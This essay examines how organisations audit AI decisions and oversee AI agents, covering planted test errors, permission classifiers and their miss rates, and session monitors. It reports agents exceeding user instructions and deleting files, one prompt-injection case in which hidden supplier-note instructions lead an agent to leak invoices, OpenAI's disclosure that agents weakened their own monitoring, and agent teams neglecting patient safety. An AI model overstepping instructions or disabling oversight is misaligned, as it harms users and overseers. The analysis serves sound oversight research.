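An auditor who sees the software's decision first may simply agree with it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An audit done this way could miss most of the software's errors.

In a blind second decision, the auditor works from the original file and commits to an answer before seeing the software's, so the organisation gets two separate judgements. It is hard for people to judge independently once they have seen the AI's answer. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists with an AI tool performed about as well as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. Those using the tool gave its answers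 too little weight and did not account for the fact that it often used the same information they did.

When an auditor disagrees with the software, the software is not necessarily wrong. Suppose they disagree on 7% of claims, but two experienced handlers who decide the same claims blind disagree on 6%. Most of the apparent errors may then be claims on which reasonable people differ. A third person should decide the disputed claims, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software.

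Blind decisions also cannot reveal a mistake that everyone has been instructed to make. Michigan's staff could have rechecked every fraud finding without seeing what MiDAS had decided and still reached the wrong answer if they averaged wages as MiDAS did.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An organisation can directly measure *d*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by planting cases with known mistakes among the real ones. Natural errors are usually too scarce to give a reliable measurement. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a representative sample contains only two defects, so missing one cuts the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

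Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of them.

Planted errors can also solve the payment problem. Suppose an insurer plants errors in 2% of the cases in a reviewer's queue and pays her a bonus for each one she catches. If a check costs her $2 and catches every error, a $100 bonus covers the cost, because she earns an average of $2 per case. This holds however rare real errors become, as long as she cannot tell which cases contain planted errors.

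Yin and colleagues, who proposed this scheme, suggest two ways to create the cases. An organisation can alter correct AI answers, which is easy to do in large numbers, or reuse real mistakes that people have already corrected. Real mistakes look more natural but may run out. The researchers assume in their calculations that reviewers respond rationally to money, and they tested the method on existing survey and protein data, so it is still uncertain how real reviewers would respond.

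Frequent practice may also help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having them search in pairs and slowing them down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. A third of the images were tests with feedback. When half of the test images, rather than a fifth, showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

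The researchers got better results by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Combined yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. Other users estimated how likely each image was to show a cancerous cell, and the researchers used the test images to correct for people's tendency to guess too low. The combined estimates missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. An insurer could similarly ask its auditors how likely each decision is to be wrong, and use planted cases to learn how accurate their estimates are.

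Planting errors is no substitute for other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An organisation must also keep its planted cases from taking effect. If a reviewer approves a deliberately wrong refusal, the system has to stop the letter before it reaches the policyholder.

### Correcting for the errors that reviewers miss

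Once an organisation has measured *d*, it can adjust its audit results. Suppose auditors find 12 errors in 3,000 cases, a rate of 0.4%, and planted cases show that they catch 60% of errors. The sample probably contained about 20 errors, so the true rate is nearer 0.67%. Over a million decisions, the unadjusted rate would miss more than 2,600 errors. The same correction applies to the rule of three. If these auditors had found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.17%, not 0.1%.

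The adjustment is only as accurate as the estimate of *d*. If auditors caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the true share of errors they catch could plausibly be between 45% and 74%. The 12 errors they found would then mean the sample contained between 16 and 27, before allowing for chance in which cases were sampled.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some AI ratings of teaching videos, and the experts who checked the ratings caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. An organisation that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch, and so underestimate its real error rate.

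False alarms, by contrast, inflate the error count. The *EduPanel* experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall, but they also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers with those rates checked 10,000 decisions of which 100 were wrong, they would catch 44 errors and raise 990 false alarms. Someone would need to confirm each objection before the organisation could count it as an error.

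### Override rates and review times

Planted cases and blind audits take effort, so managers often rely on figures that the system already records. One is the override rate, the share of the software's proposals that reviewers change. A rate of 2% may mean that the software is right 98% of the time, or that reviewers approve nearly everything without reading it.

A higher rate is not much more informative. The experts in *EduPanel* changed 21% of their own ratings after seeing wrong AI outputs and almost as many, 17%, after seeing correct ones. A manager who saw only the overall rate might have mistaken this for close scrutiny of the AI. The experts had often recognised the AI's errors but left their ratings unchanged.

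Reviewers can also change proposals at whatever rate their manager wants. If they believe that 5% looks healthy, they can change a few minor proposals each week to reach it. Managers can lower the rate by escalating easy cases that the software would have decided correctly. Measuring agreement between reviewers does not help, because two reviewers who approve everything will always agree.

Review times, which are central to the allegations against Cigna, are better evidence of neglect than of care, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Speed targets can also reward less careful reviews. Lijo imagines two analysts checking the same AI draft. One finds two wrong figures and takes 34 minutes in all, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six.

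These figures still help managers decide where to look. If a reviewer's average time suddenly halves, or one office overrides the software four times as often as another, a manager should find out why. The most informative comparison is between a reviewer's override rate on planted errors and her rate on ordinary cases. If the two are similar, she is probably not telling good decisions from bad ones.

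### Targeted review or a little attention for every case

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for concentrating on doubtful cases. People in the study made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with its predictions. Showing people those predictions added almost nothing once the AI was deciding the confident cases. Having people briefly check every case would have wasted their attention on the cases where it was least likely to help.

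But reviewing only the cases an AI flags misses the errors it fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in America's food-benefit programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, the figures rose only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect other types of error.

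An audit would modestly reduce the number of errors the home insurer corrects. Auditing 500 routine claims at half an hour each would take 250 of its 2,500 hours, so handlers would review 500 fewer escalated claims. Those escalated claims would contain about 50 errors, or fewer if the insurer skipped the least doubtful ones, while the 500 routine claims would contain about five. The insurer would therefore correct up to 45 fewer errors that year.

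In return, the insurer would learn roughly how many of its other 94,500 routine decisions were wrong. If one of the five errors came from a misread policy clause that had affected 200 claims, tracing the other affected claims would more than make up for the lost corrections. I think most organisations should spend the bulk of their review time on the cases most likely to be wrong and protect a fixed share, perhaps a tenth, for random audits. The share needs protecting because managers under pressure will be tempted to cut the checks that find the fewest errors.

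### Using AI to check AI

An AI reviewer is cheap enough to run on every case, and it does not get bored. This could ease the shortage of hours that Naito describes. The reviewer could also help people check cases themselves, for example by placing the relevant policy clause beside the photograph of the roof. Easier checks lower *c*, and with it the reward needed to make checking worthwhile.

But an AI reviewer can skimp on checks, just as a person can. Lijo had one AI system check briefs that another had written, each containing nine figures from company filings, and gave the reviewer explicit costs for checking and for missing an error. When he told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before.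 An organisation that tells its AI reviewer how reliable the software is may therefore lead it to check less.

Shared errors are harder to fix with better instructions. Suppose a second model catches 90% of the insurer's 950 routine errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, 95 errors remain. But if 400 of the errors come from a policy clause that both models misread, and the second model catches 90% of the other 550, 455 remain. That is nearly five times as many as the insurer expected, and the two models would agree on all of them.

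*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several AI systems on research papers containing 100 planted errors. There were seven errors that no system found, so running all the systems together would not have caught them either. All the systems struggled to notice when something that should have been in a paper was missing. The study suggests estimating the number of real errors of each type by dividing the number found by the share of planted ones caught, but this is impossible for a type that no system ever catches.

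A checker is more useful if it has different information from the model it checks. An insurer could give the second model the builder's original estimate instead of the data the first model extracted from it, so that the second would not rely on a figure the first had misread. According to Wharton Human AI Research, Alex Moehring found that a slightly weaker AI trained on independent information is sometimes a better partner for people than a more accurate one. The same may be true of two AI systems, though Moehring studied people working with AI.

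Naito objects that a fallible AI reviewer must be verified too, and that a person who approves work because the AI reviewer passed it is certifying something nobody has reviewed. The objection is right about responsibility, but people are also fallible reviewers, and some of the experiments above suggest that they miss about half of what they are looking for. An organisation can test an AI reviewer with far more planted cases than any person would tolerate. It should then have people decide a random sample of the cases that both the software and the AI reviewer passed, without showing them the earlier decisions. Otherwise it will find only the errors on which the two systems disagree. The same applies when AI reviewers help approve AI agents' actions.

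## AI agents: people approve only the unusual actions

An AI agent is a system that can act through software tools, for example by editing files, sending emails or running commands. A single task may take hundreds of actions, and one bad action could delete a customer's records or publish a password. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission before doing anything risky. In 2026 developers began to hand much of the work of reviewing these requests to software, which approves ordinary actions and stops the rest or refers them to a person.

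### Why people approve almost everything

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most interrupted users often. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Claude and OpenAI's Codex also seemed to use AI reviewers, which users could barely see or control.

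Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. A plan concerns what the user wants done, whereas permission requests can interrupt other work hundreds of times a day.

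*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who keep approving an agent's actions may do so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If so, a tool that uses past approvals to decide what to allow would be relying partly on approvals given for those reasons.

Approval requests also tend to leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains.

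Letting users write rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 114 of the 140 rules that participants wrote told the agent to ask each time. Agents in that group took 148 actions that overstepped their task, and users had approved 133 of them.

### Software takes over the approvals

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely, because these actions don't change the files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them. A fast check is set to block too much rather than too little, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the fast one flagged.

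If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. A user in auto mode may therefore never see a blocked action, so the exception queue is much smaller than an insurer's, where a claims handler sees every claim the software flags.

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the built-in starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

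Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The fast check alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer false alarms.

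The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

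### Testing the software against people

Anthropic then compared auto mode with people. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. The figures below are calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
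|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

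The experiment probably understates how well people do, because the testers were not protecting their own work. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. But a programmer would have to do several times better on her own code to match the software. The 17% miss rate suggests that the classifier does worse when the danger is less obvious. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

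Its data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

People and most approval software share the weakness of judging a command by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for removing temporary files that works as expected in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in the second project defines "clean" differently. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment. It shows an AI approver what changed, then keeps or undoes the result.

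On 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, with its classifier running on an OpenAI model. The gap was larger on tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, but the researchers had built those tasks to test this weakness. Caper can undo changes to files, but no system can undo an email that someone has already read, so it suits coding agents better than office agents.

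### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users were already giving up step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by their 750th session, users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action.

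That requirement would achieve little if people approved as carelessly as the testers did. But the interruptions do not show that monitoring works. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow or doing too much. The interruption rate, like an insurer's override rate, measures how often people step in, not what share of the errors they catch.

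Monitoring also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Bainbridge's evidence suggested that people cannot effectively watch a quiet display for much more than half an hour. Programmers can at least test the finished code, but a lawyer checking a contract written by an agent may need nearly as much expertise and time as it would take to write one.

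Claude also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This gives the agent some control over which decisions go to a person. Asking helps when Claude detects its own uncertainty, but an agent that has confidently misunderstood an instruction will not ask.

### When each step is allowed but the result is not

An agent's actions build on one another, whereas an insurer can usually judge each claim separately. If each of 500 actions had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 39%, and any later action might rely on it.

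A sequence of actions can also do harm when no single action looks wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the full invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless she knows what went into the file.

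The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge such requests. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe ones. A second group, who saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, approved 32.5%. A third group saw the same facts with a one-sentence summary of the combined effect, and approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from the instruction and log. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance, and the summary did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. The median decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 with the ordinary prompt.

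An audit that samples individual actions could also find nothing wrong with the invoice task, so auditors need to sample whole sessions. Automatic monitoring needs to cover whole sessions too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's entire session and can pause it and alert the user.

### What the supervisor sees

Agents can affect the evidence people use to supervise them. An agent may write the request for permission, the summary of its work and some of the files a reviewer would check. Mitchell and colleagues argue that keeping a person in the loop works only if that person can independently see what is happening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue and to plant harmless-looking summaries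 for tired reviewers.

Developers have started to separate evidence about an agent's actions from the agent's own account of them. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic found that including this material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Hossain and colleagues take the facts in their summaries from a separate recorder.

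Companies also need to protect their monitoring from the agents. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)). An insurer can normally trust its records of what its claims software decided, even when the software misreads a policy. A company that uses agents cannot assume this, so it should keep its logs where the agents cannot change them.

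### Responsibility in teams of agents

Companies increasingly have several agents share a task, which makes it more likely that no agent takes responsibility for a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

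The teams put less weight on safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But when the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

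Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the recommender results less well. An AI model that had been given each run's outcome labelled the behaviours, and the outcomes may have influenced its labels.

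In the sepsis task, the gap did not close when programmers reviewed one another's work or when each was told that it was personally responsible for safety. Requiring them to escalate safety concerns to the manager also failed, because escalation doesn't help if nobody has looked for the problem.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable arrangement, but the specification alone helped only modestly. All the models were Anthropic's, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

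People leave problems to one another in the same way, as the head of TD Bank's US anti-money-laundering programme did with the figures on David's network. But a regulator could at least hold her to account. An AI safety lead can find errors, but it cannot compensate anyone for those it misses.

### Who answers for an automatically approved action

Suppose an employee of a bookkeeping firm asks an agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes a client's current records. Software approved the deletion, so no person decided to allow it. The client would probably make a claim against the firm, which had agreed to look after the records and chose to use the agent.

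A firm would struggle to blame its AI agent for harm. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a firm cannot rely on an agent's unpredictability either. The legal test is generally whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. The FCA has said that financial firms and their senior managers remain responsible.

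The employee is a less likely target. If she gave a reasonable instruction and used the approval settings her employer had chosen, it is hard to see what she did wrong. She would be in a weaker position if she had broken company policy by turning off the safeguards.

The firm's contract with the developer would largely determine whether the firm could recover its losses. A contract can cap what the developer owes or require the firm to review risky actions, but it generally cannot remove the rights of a client who never agreed to it. Anthropic could point to its public advice to review high-stakes changes. The firm could reply that Anthropic had made automatic approval the default and promoted it as safer than manual review.

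Existing law only partly settles that argument. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed that a supplier of job-screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The ruling did not decide whether the supplier was liable, and neither this case nor the Air Canada case concerned an action approved by software. The EU's revised product liability rules take account of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. But only individuals can claim compensation under them, and not for the loss of data used professionally, so the rules would not help the bookkeeping firm's business client.

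A newer case may clarify what developers owe the public. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations concern OpenAI's own conduct more than its customers' use of agents.

### Putting a name on each approval

Blycha and colleagues point out that technical records can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who was legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person or organisation. An employer could also record which employee gave each approval. Investigators would then know whom to ask, and a manager could see if someone had approved 400 requests in an afternoon.

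An employer may wrongly treat the approver's name in the log as proof of fault. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. An employee who did the same would look careless in the log, even though most people in her position might have done it too. She would be in Elish's moral crumple zone, and her own click would be the evidence against her. Threatening her with blame would not reliably keep her attentive, because when errors are rare, the penalty must be very large to have that effect.

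She may also not have had time to judge. In Hossain's study, people who saw the combined effect took a median of 33 seconds per request. At that rate, 200 requests would take almost two hours a day. An employer that expects her to finish her other work as well has effectively decided that she will not read them all.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends assigning responsibility only where a person has control. It notes that a system can record a reviewer's rejection and still leave the action possible. A named approval alone shows little more than who gave it, so a fair record would also include what the reviewer saw, how long she had, how many requests she had already handled that day and whether her refusal would have stopped the action.

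For automatic approvals, the record should name the manager who chose the permission settings, not the employee who was using the agent. The manager, unlike the employee, can change the settings and have staff audit complete sessions. She can also find out how often the software is wrong.

Employees could then approve only the actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, a person would review eight actions in every thousand and could spend several minutes on each. But Anthropic relied on Claude for that estimate, and software would still have to recognise an irreversible action before escalating it. The employee would also need to see the steps that led to the action, or she could approve sending the full invoices to the auditor.
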